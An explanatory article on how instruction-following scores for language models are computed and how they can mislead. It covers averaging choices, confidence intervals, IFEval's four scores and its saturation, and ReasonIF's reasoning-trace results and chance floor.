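# Instruction-following scores: what they measure and how they can mislead about reliability

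## What an instruction-following score counts

An instruction-following score (IFS) is the share of a language model's outputs that pass a check for obeying an instruction. It runs from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.60 means that 60 of every 100 outputs passed. Developers use such scores to compare models and to see whether a round of training helped. People also treat them as a measure of reliability, a stronger claim that the scores only partly support. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) raised one model's score from 0.11 to 0.27, which more than doubled its rate of obedience, but the model still broke the instruction in about three out of four outputs.

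An *instruction* is one requirement in a prompt that an output either meets or does not, such as "use fewer than 80 words" or "do not use commas". A prompt can contain several instructions. Many papers call each requirement a constraint and use "instruction" for the whole request, which makes their abbreviations easy to misread. For example, ISR in *SciMIF* (2026), a benchmark for scientific tasks, is the share of requests for which the output met every constraint. A *checker* is the program or model that decides whether an output met an instruction. A *category* is a group of instructions of one kind, such as word limits, with its own success rate.

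Kwon and colleagues give the score in its most general form. A test set has $n$ items. Item $i$ contains an instruction $x_i^{\text{inst}}$, the model produces an output $\hat{y}_i$, and the checker $g$ returns 1 if the output obeys the instruction and 0 if it does not. The score is the mean of those results:

$$\text{IFS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i^{\text{inst}}, \hat{y}_i)$$

There is no partial credit. If the limit is "fewer than 80 words", a reply of 81 words gets the same 0 as a reply of 800. The score also doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is correct, so a wrong answer in perfect JSON (a standard machine-readable format) scores 1 on a JSON instruction. Each ReasonIF item combines an instruction with a question in mathematics, science or common sense, and Kwon and colleagues report accuracy on the questions separately.

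Kwon and colleagues point out that the formula leaves two choices open. The first is which instructions to average, since the same formula works for a single category. The second is which part of the output to check. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its main response, and the checker can extract either one. The same model can therefore get widely different scores on the same questions, depending on which part is checked.

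Short programs check five of ReasonIF's six categories by matching strings or patterns. The sixth asks the model to reason in a given language, which simple rules detect badly, so Kwon and colleagues used a language-identification tool. Programs can check things like word counts definitively, but they limit what a score can cover. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually, where the finished text looks the same whether or not the model did so. A score from program checkers is therefore an average over instructions that leave visible evidence in the text, and it mostly leaves out instructions about how to do the work.

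### How category rates combine

Suppose category $c$ has $n_c$ test items and the model obeys a share $r_c$ of them. The total score is then the sum of each category's rate times its share of the items:

$$\text{IFS} = \sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{n}\, r_c$$

A plain mean of the category rates, $\frac{1}{C}\sum_c r_c$ for $C$ categories, is guaranteed to equal the rate over all items only when all categories have the same size. ReasonIF's categories are close to equal: of its 300 items, 56 forbid commas, 53 set a word limit, 52 specify a language, 49 require a closing disclaimer, 47 require JSON and 43 require capital letters. A model that always follows the no-comma instruction and no other would have a rate over all items of 56/300, or 0.187. A model that always follows only the capital-letters instruction would get 43/300, or 0.143. The plain mean would be 0.167 for both.

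Statisticians call the size-weighted version micro-averaging and the plain version macro-averaging. Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that, for text classifiers, micro-averaging represents the sample faithfully but can let large categories dominate. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, used plain means across instruction types so that frequent types would not dominate rare ones. Neither version is right in general. A company that requests JSON in nearly all its prompts would want weights that match its own traffic, which no published total uses.

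The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two models even when their outputs stay the same. *LIFBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of instructions attached to very long inputs, weights its eleven tasks by how demanding their scoring rubrics are. With those weights, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scores 0.547 and InternLM2.5-7b-chat-1m scores 0.523. With an unweighted mean of the same task scores, InternLM leads, with about 0.58 to Qwen's 0.56.

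A similar ambiguity arises when prompts carry different numbers of instructions. Say a model obeys the only instruction in one prompt and one of the four in another. Averaging the two prompts' shares gives (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, while pooling the five instructions gives 2/5 = 0.40. *SciMIF* lists a formula of each type, under the names CSR and DRFR, next to the all-or-nothing ISR, which would be 0.50 here. (Its DRFR runs over a set of scoring questions written for each request, so on real data the items differ as well as the averaging.)

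Even with equal weights and equal sizes, a total can hide most of what a user wants to know. Take two invented models and six categories of 50 items each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of categories 1 to 3 | 30 of 50 (0.6) | 50 of 50 (1.0) |
| Each of categories 4 to 6 | 30 of 50 (0.6) | 10 of 50 (0.2) |
| All 300 items | 180 of 300 (0.60) | 180 of 300 (0.60) |

Model B is the clear choice for someone whose instructions all fall in the first three categories, but it would fail four times in five for someone who needs the other three. The shared score of 0.60 doesn't help either person choose. Model B's score also depends on how many instructions each category contains. With the same category rates but ReasonIF's category sizes, it would be 0.63 if the three perfect categories were the three largest and 0.57 if they were the three smallest. Model A's score would stay at 0.60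 whatever the sizes.

Published results show milder versions of the same thing. *ScopeIF* (2026) sorts instructions into five categories by the scope they apply to. The frontier model Seed-2.0-Pro followed 75.1% of instructions in its best category and 59.8% in its worst. *Harness-IF* (2026) covers 12 frontier models and 256 rules for coding agents. Every model did worse on rules that went against its default behavior, and the aggregate scores obscured this gap.

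Senthil Kumar's experiment is the clearest of these because the model's weights never change. He ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction, once with the built-in thinking mode on and once with it off. Thinking lowered the share of prompts obeyed in full by between 0.55 and 3.52 percentage points, but between 10 and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Scores rose 5.3 points on instructions that need counting or coordination across the whole answer, and fell 8.5 points on those that depend on exact local form. He defined these two groups after looking at the Qwen3 results, which makes the sizes of the gain and loss somewhat less reliable. However, the same split appeared in all four models of a second family, Hunyuan, whose overall scores mostly rose with thinking on.

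### How far chance moves a score

A score comes from a sample of prompts, and another sample would give a somewhat different number. For a mean of 0-or-1 results the usual measure of that wobble is the standard error, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed score:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For 180 passes in 300, the standard error is 0.028. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.545 to 0.655. The method used to calculate a 95% interval should capture the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. If two models score 0.60 and 0.55 on separate sets of 300 items, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.03 to 0.13, which includes zero, so the models are not clearly different. If both models answered the same items, comparing them item by item usually gives a narrower interval.

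The textbook interval breaks down near the ends of the scale. A model that passes every item has a standard error of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and implies certainty, even after three items. The Wilson interval avoids this. For $x$ passes in $n$ items, and with $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

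The Wilson interval in effect adds about four imaginary results to the data, half passes and half failures. This pulls the middle of the interval towards 0.5, with less effect as $n$ grows. For 180 passes in 300, it gives 0.544 to 0.654, almost the same as the textbook interval. Anglin's worked example shows that the difference is larger when there are few cases. A rate of 0.88 on 300 cases has a textbook interval of 0.843 to 0.917 and a Wilson interval of 0.838 to 0.912. On 30 cases, the textbook interval is 0.763 to 0.996 and the Wilson interval is 0.719 to 0.955.

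Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods by simulation. They drew true success rates at random, generated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items from each, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Textbook 95% intervals contained it too rarely, and only 92.5% of the time even at 100 items. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to 95% at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail scores.

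Large benchmarks usually need the same care, because they tend to be bundles of small ones. Bowyer and colleagues concede that the textbook interval works with thousands of items, but they argue for treating each sub-task separately, because results from two different sub-tasks are not draws from one distribution. The relevant $n$ is then the size of the category. Model B's 10 passes in 50 give a Wilson interval of 0.11 to 0.33, and its 50 passes in 50 give 0.93 to 1. Category rates are more informative than the total but less certain.

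All these formulas also assume independent results, which isn't the case when several instructions share a prompt or when a tester runs each prompt many times and counts every run as a fresh item. Thirty prompts run ten times each provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports the size of the effect in a different setting, models playing strategic games. Resampling whole groups of related trials produced intervals a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson's for the individual models, and 7.6 times as wide for the pooled estimate. The factor will differ between tests.

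### Average, every time, and enough

An instruction-following score measures how often a model obeys, averaged over the mix of instructions in the test. People also use it to judge whether the model obeys every time and whether its performance is good enough for some use, but the formula doesn't compute either of these.

A mean score does not show how a model's failures are spread across prompts and runs, so it cannot show how often the model obeys a prompt every time. A model that always obeys 60% of prompts and never obeys the rest scores 0.60, and so does a model with a 0.6 chance of obeying any prompt on each run. If each prompt is run three times, the first model passes all three runs on 60% of the prompts, and the second does so on about 22% (0.6 cubed). The first model is predictable once someone has found out which prompts it fails, but no prompt has a predictable result with the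 second.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) counts how often protective behaviours appear in 30 runs of one scenario. Where a behaviour appeared in all 30, the Wilson interval is 0.886 to 1.000, so a true failure rate of one run in nine is still just consistent with the result. The interval applies only to repeats of that scenario and doesn't support conclusions about others.

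Test data can't determine whether a rate is high enough, because that depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anything catches it. Malformed JSON is easy to detect. If software retries after each failure and the tries are independent, a model with a rate of 0.6 produces valid JSON within three tries about 94% of the time. If the model always fails on the same prompts, retrying doesn't help. Kwon and colleagues mention a model that writes financial reports and ignores an instruction to leave out restricted investment information. A rate of 0.6 would be useless there, and 0.99 might be too, because one leaked passage may violate regulations.

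### Older measures with the same name

An instruction-following score now usually means the average of 0-or-1 checks, but an earlier measure had the same name. *Becoming self-instruct* (AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much cruder "Instruction Following Score", which measures whether a model's output looks like a reply. A base model, trained only to predict text, tends to continue the prompt. Given "What if people had 40 legs?", it may produce another question of the same sort, while a model tuned on instructions answers the question.

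They built their data from the first instruction and first response of each conversation in OpenAssistant, an open collection of chats. They joined each instruction to its response and cut the text at different places. A cut at the natural boundary gives back the instruction and its response. An earlier cut leaves a fragment such as "What if", followed by the rest of the question, with or without the response after it. They labelled the text after the cut 1, for "answer-like", if it was a response on its own, and 0 if it continued the instruction, even if an answer followed. A classifier from the BERT family, trained on this labelled text, reached an accuracy of 0.970 on validation data, with a precision of 0.983 and a recall of 0.925.

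To score a model, AlShikh and colleagues gave it 7,340 instructions, roughly half of them cut off, and ran the classifier on its responses. Asking for the rest of a cut-off instruction is a sensible response, and it counts as answer-like. The paper's introduction defines the score as the ratio of answer-like to continuation-like responses, which could exceed 1, but a later section defines it as the share of all responses that are answer-like. The published figures fit the second definition.

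The figures themselves are odd if one takes the name at face value. GPT-4 scored 0.88. GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, scored 0.68, above the 0.62 of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The base model LLaMA-7B went from 0.34 to 0.75 when the researchers added a short suffix to each prompt, with no training whatever. The suffix made the text look like a place where an answer comes next. (For the larger LLaMA models the table of baselines seems to contain the wrong rows: it has 0.81 and 0.74, the values those models got with the suffix, while another table puts them at 0.31 and 0.33 without it.)

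AlShikh and colleagues deliberately left out response quality and called their criterion necessary but not sufficient for a chat model. They wanted a signal for when to stop training. As they tuned LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the score levelled off at 0.9 to 0.95 after about 8,000 of the roughly 410,000 available examples, while results on a separate test of how far the models avoided taking sides on matters of taste kept changing. Classifier errors may partly explain why the score levelled off below 1. If the classifier's recall on validation data carried over to these models, it would have rejected about 7.5% of genuine answers, and a model that always answered would have scored near 0.93.

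Hida, Ohmura and Sekiya (2024), in *Evaluation of Instruction-Following Ability for Large Language Models on Story-Ending Generation*, also report an instruction-following score, using a reading-comprehension model as the checker. A language model is asked to write a particular kind of ending to a short story, such as a dangerous one. The checker sees that ending with three others and picks the one that fits the request. The score is the share of correct picks. Endings written by people scored 0.868, below Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B, which both scored 0.891. In a sample of 45, human raters gave endings that passed the check a higher mark for following the instruction than endings that failed, 4.10 against 3.05 on a five-point scale. This suggests that the checker separates good endings from bad ones on average, but small gaps near the top of its scale mean very little.

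Some measures with similar names count failures, so a lower number is better. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) defines an Instruction-Following Failure Rate, which uses only the questions that a model answers correctly under ordinary instructions. The model is then told to answer those questions differently, and the rate is the share on which it gives the ordinary answer anyway.

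*LIFBENCH* uses the same abbreviation, IFS, for Instruction Following *Stability*. It groups a model's outputs by one feature of the input (length, wording, or the variable parts of the instruction), computes a performance score for each group, and divides the standard deviation of those scores by their mean. Group scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.14. The index measures only variation, so a model that scored 0.1 in every group would get a perfect 0. *LIFBENCH* therefore reports performance separately. A steadier model can perform worse, as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did when compared with GPT-4: its IFS was slightly better, at 0.102 against 0.107, but its performance score was lower. GPT-4o was the steadiest of the twenty models, at 0.079. In ReasonIF's sense of IFS, the same figure would mean failure in more than nine outputs out of ten.

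## How IFEval gets four scores from one set of answers

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the benchmark that Senthil Kumar ran with thinking on and off. Zhou and colleagues, who worked at Google and Yale University, wanted a test that anyone could repeat cheaply with the same result. Human raters are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. A judge model (a language model that does the checking) is faster, but its mistakes affect the score. IFEval therefore uses only "verifiable instructions", which a short program can check. It excludes instructions such as writing in a funny tone, because readers disagree about what is funny.

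Most of IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction concern keywords, length, letter case, punctuation, language or format. A few are odder, such as repeating the request before answering it or giving two different responses. Many have blanks that each prompt fills in its own way, such as a number of words or a list of forbidden ones. The checks are very literal, as these four show:

| Instruction | What the checker does | A response that would still pass |
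|---|---|---|
| Answer with at most N words | Counts the words and compares the total with N | A short answer that is false |
| Use no commas | Searches the response for a comma | Run-on sentences that nobody would want to read |
| Put the entire output in JSON | Tries to read the response as JSON | Valid JSON with every field empty |
| Repeat the request, then answer | Compares the start of the response with the request | The request followed by nonsense |

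In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, where and in what year, in fewer than 487 words. The response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876 in a single line, and it passes because it is short. A response with the wrong inventor or no year would also pass, because the checker tests only the word limit. Even a model that ignored the limit would probably pass, because it is hard to write 487 words in answer to a question that needs about ten.

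The other example asks the model to repeat the request word for word and then give a funny name for a new time zone. The response repeats the request, suggests "Timey-Wimey 5:28" and explains that the name is easy to remember because it is alliterative. The name rhymes but isn't alliterative, yet the response also passes. ReasonIF has a separate accuracy score, but IFEval doesn't measure whether an answer is true, useful or sensible.

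Zhou and colleagues could have made the prompts by attaching random instructions to requests such as "write an essay". They saw two problems with this. Some instructions would conflict, for example one that sets the number of paragraphs at five and one that allows fewer than 20 words. Also, if every word limit had the same phrasing, a good score might only show that the model copes with that phrase. So they worked in four steps:

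1. They generated base prompts, each with one to three randomly chosen instructions at the end.
2. They gave a language model a few worked examples and used it to find illogical prompts, which they removed.
3. They used a similar method to reword each remaining prompt.
4. They checked and edited the reworded prompts by hand, one at a time.

The percentages that Zhou and colleagues published are consistent with 834 instructions across the 541 prompts, or about 1.5 per prompt. Phrasing varies from prompt to prompt, but each prompt has only one wording, so IFEval can't show whether a model would follow the same request if it were worded slightly differently.

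### Strict and loose checks

Even simple instructions have edge cases. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model might put that sentence in bold using Markdown, a plain-text formatting notation, which adds two asterisks on each side. A program that compares characters would then fail the answer, even though a reader would see the right ending.

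The *strict* score applies the checker to the response exactly as the model wrote it. The *loose* score also applies it to edited copies. There are three possible edits:

- remove Markdown font marks such as asterisks;
- remove the first line, which is often an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:";
- remove the last line, which is often something like "Hope it helps."

Each edit can be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the response: one with no edit, three with one edit, three with two and one with all three. Write $T_1$ to $T_8$ for these transformations and $g$ for the strict checker. The loose result for an instruction $x$ and a response $\hat{y}$ is then

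$$g_{\text{loose}}(x, \hat{y}) = \max_{t = 1, \dots, 8} g\big(x, T_t(\hat{y})\big)$$

Under the loose score, an instruction counts as followed if any of the eight versions of the response passes. One of those versions is the unedited response, so the loose score can never be lower than the strict score on the same outputs.

Loose scoring removes some false failures but adds some false passes. Suppose the limit is 100 words, and the model writes an opening line of 40 words followed by 90 more. The response has 130 words, so it fails the strict check. Without its first line it has 90, so it passes the loose check, although the user still received all 130. Zhou and colleagues point out this weakness with word counts. It affects maximum lengths but not minimum ones, because the edits can only shorten a text.

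The formula also uses the best version for each instruction separately. For example, a prompt might ask for a title in double angular brackets and forbid commas. If the response opens with the line `<<Winter, Again>>` and contains no other comma, the full response passes the title check, and the version without the first line passes the comma check. The loose score counts both instructions as followed, even though no single version follows both.

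Whether the strict or loose check is better depends on how the output will be used. Someone reading an email won't mind a postscript in bold. Software that parses JSON will usually report an error if "Sure, here it is:" comes before it, so passing the loose check doesn't mean the output will work. Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one and report both.

### Counting prompts or counting instructions

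The other choice is what to count. The *instruction-level rate* is the share of single instructions that the model obeyed, counted over all prompts. The *prompt-level rate* is the share of prompts in which it obeyed every instruction. With strict and loose versions of each, one set of responses produces four scores. Zhou and colleagues collected responses from GPT-4 in November 2023 and from PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, in August 2023:

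| | Prompt-level (%) | Instruction-level (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, strict | 76.89 | 83.57 |
| GPT-4, loose | 79.30 | 85.37 |
| PaLM 2 S, strict | 43.07 | 55.76 |
| PaLM 2 S, loose | 46.95 | 59.11 |

Both models are long out of date, but the table still shows how much the scoring choice matters. The same GPT-4 responses score 76.89 or 85.37, a difference of 8.48 points. For PaLM 2 S the difference is 16.04 points. Most of each difference comes from counting instructions instead of prompts, which adds 6.68 points to GPT-4's score under strict checks. Moving from strict to loose checks adds only about two.

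The gap between the two rates depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. If a model answers ten prompts with two instructions each and breaks four of the 20 instructions, its instruction-level rate is 16/20, or 80%. If the four failures are in just two prompts, the other eight prompts are perfect and the prompt-level rate is also 80%. If they are in four different prompts, only six are perfect and the prompt-level rate is 60%.

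The instruction-level and prompt-level rates can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a second model breaks six instructions, all within three prompts. Its instruction-level rate is worse than that of the model with four scattered failures (70% against 80%), but its prompt-level rate is better (70% against 60%).

The general limits are easy to derive. Suppose there are $N$ prompts with $m$ instructions each, and the instruction-level rate is $p$. The model has then broken $Nm(1-p)$ instructions. They spoil the most prompts when each falls in a different one, which makes $Nm(1-p)$ failed prompts. They spoil the fewest when they are packed together, $m$ to a prompt, which makes $N(1-p)$. The prompt-level rate $P$ therefore lies in this range:

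$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - m(1-p)\big) \;\le\; P \;\le\; p$$

With two instructions per prompt and $p = 0.8$, this gives the 60% and 80% of the example. With ten instructions and $p = 0.9$, the range runs from 0 to 90%, so a high instruction-level rate is compatible with a model that never gets a whole prompt right. (Multiplying $p$ by itself $m$ times gives a value inside the range, but it is the right one only if failures are independent.)

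IFEval's prompts don't all have the same number of instructions. The lower limit still holds if $m$ is the average number per prompt, but the upper limit can fail. For example, if a model breaks all three instructions in one prompt and obeys the only instruction in another, its prompt-level rate is 50% and its instruction-level rate is 25%.

GPT-4's strict scores correspond to 137 broken instructions and 125 failed prompts. If each broken instruction had been in a different prompt, 137 prompts would have failed and the prompt-level rate would have been 74.7%, slightly below the actual 76.89%. GPT-4 therefore seldom broke two instructions in the same prompt. One reason is that many prompts have only one instruction. The 541 prompts have one to three instructions each and 834 in total, so at least 248 of them must have only one.

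The strict prompt-level rate is the most relevant of the four scores for someone who needs the whole output to be right. The instruction-level rate is more useful to a developer looking for the kinds of instruction a model handles badly.

### Scores in late 2026

Scores have since moved close to the top of the scale, even for very small models. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (October 27, 2026) reports an IFEval score of 96.66 for LFM3-1.7B, a text model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). When compressed, the model fits in about one gigabyte of memory. LLM Reference's *IFEval* page, which collects published results, ranked it second among 151 models in November 2026, with its score rounded to 96.7. The page doesn't record who evaluated the top entry, which scored 96.8.

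Much larger models do no better. On the same page, Sarvam-105B, with 105 billion parameters, scores 96.5. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, with 750 billion, scores 92.4, slightly below the 93.0 of iFLYTEK's Spark-X2.5-4B, which has about 4 billion. All of these figures come from model cards, the pages on which developers describe their own models. The developers have an interest in reporting high scores, but anyone with the model and the public test can try to repeat them.

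Sarvam's score is the most informative of the group because the company specifies that it is strict prompt-level accuracy, averaged over four samples, with the model in thinking mode. GPT-4's 76.89 is also strict prompt-level accuracy. GPT-4 failed 125 of the 541 prompts in 2023, and Sarvam-105B failed an average of about 19. This is a large improvement, but Sarvam-105B still failed about one prompt in 29 on a test where some of the instructions are hard to break.

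LLM Reference records which of the four scores was reported for only one of its 25 highest entries, Sarvam's. It labels two others "loose" but doesn't specify whether they count prompts or instructions. For the other 22, it specifies neither detail.

Liquid AI has used a fifth score, the average of the strict and loose versions of both rates. It describes this method in its card for an earlier model, LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct, on Ollama (a service for running models locally). GPT-4's 2023 score would have been 81.28 by this method, 4.4 points above its strict prompt-level rate. LFM3's 96.66 may be the same kind of average. It can't be any of the four scores from a single run of the full test, because the closest possible results are 523 of 541 prompts (96.67%) and 806 of 834 instructions (96.64%). It must be an average over several scores or runs, or come from a modified test. If it is the four-way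 average, the strict prompt-level rate is probably somewhat lower.

### What the test can still separate

Test designers call a benchmark *saturated* when the leading models all score near the maximum. In *EUREKA*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) chose benchmarks for a Microsoft Research test suite on which, as a rough rule, all or about half of the models scored below 80%, either overall or in some important condition. They included IFEval, but it would probably not qualify with the leading models of late 2026, since the best 22 on LLM Reference all score above 80. They object to saturated tests because these leave little room to find serious failures or compare models, and make it hard to know what a gain of one or two points means.

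The gap between LFM3-1.7B and Sarvam-105B, for example, is 0.16 points, which is less than the 0.18 points a single prompt is worth. If a model passed 523 of the 541 prompts in one run, the 95% Wilson interval for its true rate would be 94.8% to 97.9%. Ranking models within that range is close to pointless, even when their results all use the same type of score.

The table on the Ollama card lists Llama 3.2 1B Instruct at 52.37 and LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct at 86.23. The choice of scoring method is unlikely to produce a gap as large as 34 points between two models of similar size, so IFEval is still a reasonable way to find small models that handle simple format instructions badly.

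IFEval scores can also show damage from compression. According to PrismML's model cards, as quoted by LLM Reference, a 27-billion-parameter model scores 85.03 when its weights take only three values and 79.11 in a 1-bit version. If these are prompt-level rates from single runs, the 95% interval for the gap is about 1.4 to 10.5 points.

IFEval no longer separates strong models from weak ones. Liquid AI's table for LFM3 makes this clear because it also includes IFBench, a later benchmark with kinds of instruction that IFEval lacks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

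| Model | Parameters (billions) | IFEval | IFBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 | 96.66 | 73.03 | 63.37 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 | 95.39 | 60.48 | 57.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7 | 92.52 | 38.16 | 75.76 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7 | 92.08 | 48.84 | 80.40 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 | 90.02 | 44.56 | 57.88 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.5 | 87.83 | 62.08 | 65.15 |

The six models score within 9 points of each other on IFEval but are spread over 35 points on IFBench, the newer test. Qwen3.5-4B drops from third on IFEval to last on IFBench, while MiniCPM5-2B rises from last to second. Qwen3.5-9B scores below LFM3-1.7B on both tests but 17 points above it on the science questions. Liquid AI selected these tests and reports its own model first on both IFEval and IFBench, so the exact gaps deserve some caution. But the change in order between the two tests doesn't depend on Liquid AI's own models. The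 order may change because developers can train on the 25 kinds of instruction in IFEval.

### What an unlabelled score is worth

A score reported without its method could represent a range of results. If LG counted prompts to get K-EXAONE 2.0's score of 92.4, the model failed about 41 of them, and its instruction-level rate could be as high as 95.1%. If LG counted instructions, the model broke about 63 of them, and its prompt-level rate could be as low as 88%. The uncertainty in either direction is several points, even before accounting for whether the checks were strict or loose. That is roughly the gap between K-EXAONE 2.0 and LFM3-1.7B. An unlabelled score is therefore good enough to tell a model in the fifties from one in the nineties, but not to tell 92 from 96.

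Other settings matter as much as the scoring, and the same model can have different IFEval scores in different reports. In the Hugging Face post *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge*, Liquid AI tested every model with reasoning turned off. Qwen3.5-4B scored 86.2 there, compared with 92.52 in the LFM3 table, and Gemma 4 E4B scored 87.9, compared with 90.02. MiniCPM5-2B scored 87.83 in the LFM3 table and 86.7 on the model card from its developer, OpenBMB.

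Results can vary even with identical settings. Balachandran and colleagues ran each model three times on the same prompts at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. On a sample of IFEval, the three runs of Gemini 1.5 Pro differed on 14% of cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model and was unusually variable in their data (two of the Llama models were almost perfectly consistent), but this variation shows why developers should report an average over several runs, as Sarvam did.

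The most extreme report concerns IFStruct, another instruction-following test in Liquid AI's tables. A user trying to reproduce the company's results asked for the exact settings on its Hugging Face page. The user had got scores of 86.00, 61.50 and 16.00 from one copy of Qwen3.5-4B with the same random seeds, changing only the thinking mode and the rule for where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. Nobody appears to have confirmed these scores independently, but published scores for the model also differ widely. The user was trying to match a score of 36.25, while Liquid AI's later LFM3 table lists the same model at 87.05.

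## A rise from 0.11 to 0.27 in ReasonIF

Kwon and colleagues at Together AI, a company that hosts open models, and Stanford University released ReasonIF in October 2025 and published it in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. The score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, rose from 0.11 to 0.27 through finetuning (further training on a small set of examples).

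The 300 questions come from five existing collections: 53 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, 59 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, 54 problems from the AMC and 61 from the AIME (both mathematics competitions), and 73 very hard science questions from GPQA Diamond. Each question comes with one instruction. In one example from Together AI's *Large Reasoning Models Fail to Follow Instructions During Reasoning* (2025), a model has to work out how many clips someone sold in April and May while reasoning only in Arabic. In another, it has to find a palindrome using fewer than 860 words of reasoning.

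Kwon and colleagues tested six open models with 14 to 671 billion parameters. They left out closed models such as Claude because the companies' interfaces didn't provide the reasoning traces. Every model answered the same questions under two conditions. In one, the instruction applied to the reasoning trace. In the other, it applied to the main response, where the model had to write out its reasoning.

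### Traces and main responses

On average, the models obeyed the instruction in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of main responses. Qwen3-235B scored highest on main responses, at 78.7%, but only 25.0% on traces. That is about 236 passes for main responses and 75 for traces, on the same 300 pairs of question and instruction.

The reasoning-trace scores came from very few categories of instruction. All six models scored zero on JSON and capital letters in their traces, although GPT-OSS-120B followed 75% of the JSON instructions in its main responses. Together AI's post describes the trace rates for these two categories as near 0%, with a few percent for the best model. One pass in 47 JSON items is 2.1%, so the two accounts may differ by only an item or two. Models followed language instructions most often. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in the right language on all 52 items, which contributes 52/300, or 0.173,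 to its total score.

Formatting the trace is harder than formatting the main response, because the model must follow the instruction while it is still solving the problem. When only the main response has to be formatted, the model can think in any form and then write a clean copy. This difference probably explains some of the gap between 15.6% and 57.3%, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to carelessness about traces.

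The models may also misidentify which part of their output counts as "reasoning". In one of Together AI's examples, GPT-OSS-120B was told to reason in Spanish about the angle between two lines. It solved the problem in English, and its trace ended with a plan to produce the Spanish reasoning afterwards. The model clearly picked up the instruction but seems to have applied it to the response instead of the trace.

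Kwon and colleagues tested this explanation with a second prompt, which named the tags that mark the start and end of the trace. They found no significant difference in the scores of three models, two DeepSeek distillations and GLM-4.5-Air. That is decent evidence against this explanation for those models. But the test included neither GPT-OSS model, so confusion about the word "reasoning" remains possible for the model in the finetuning experiment.

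### The score for ignoring every instruction

A model can pass some checks by accident. The *floor* is the score it would get if it ignored every instruction, and any claim about obedience should compare the model's score with that floor.

A model that ignores the instructions in ReasonIF would still score above zero because of two categories, word limits and language. For word limits, Kwon and colleagues measured the length of a model's traces without any instruction and set the limit at the 20th percentile, so a fifth of its normal traces are already short enough. They chose this level so that a rate of 20% on word limits would be easy to recognise as no obedience at all. In the language category, 14 of the 52 items ask for English, which most of these models reason in anyway.

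Kwon and colleagues don't give a floor for the total score, but the category sizes are enough to estimate one. A model that always reasons in English and pays no attention to instructions should pass about 20% of the 53 word-limit items and all 14 English items:

$$\text{floor} \approx \frac{0.2 \times 53 + 14}{300} = \frac{24.6}{300} = 0.082$$

GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.11 before finetuning, or about 33 passes in 300. A model that ignored every instruction would still pass about 25, a baseline score of about 0.08. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's starting score could therefore be accidental, and even the six-model average of 0.156 is less than twice the baseline.

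The estimate depends on a few assumptions, and they don't all err in the same direction. The word limits in the published test come from GPT-OSS-120B, which Kwon and colleagues picked because it usually wrote the shortest traces of the six models. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a research note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also found that GPT-OSS-120B's outputs tend to be shorter than those of GPT-OSS-20B. The smaller model would then stay under the word limit less than 20% of the time. If it did so 10% of the time, the floor would be 0.064, and if it never did so by accident, the floor would be 0.047.

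The floor could instead be higher, because the estimate assumes that a model never avoids commas by chance, and a short trace for an easy sum might well contain none. If that happened on one no-comma item in ten, the floor would rise from 0.082 to 0.101, which is nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's score. The estimate also assumes no accidental passes on capital letters, JSON or disclaimers, which is safe for GPT-OSS-20B because it scored zero on all three before finetuning.

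Luck with word limits alone probably doesn't explain the eight or so passes above the floor. If the 14 English items count as passes, the model would need 19 accidental passes on word limits to reach 33. At a 20% chance each, that would happen about once in 200 tests. So GPT-OSS-20B probably either obeyed some instructions or happened to avoid commas on some items.

The floor also affects how to interpret the category rates. Kwon and colleagues report that every model scored over 27% on language, but a model that always reasons in English can score almost the same by passing 14 of the 52 items (26.9%). A score near 27% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has even a partial ability to reason in a requested language.

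### Where the extra passes came from

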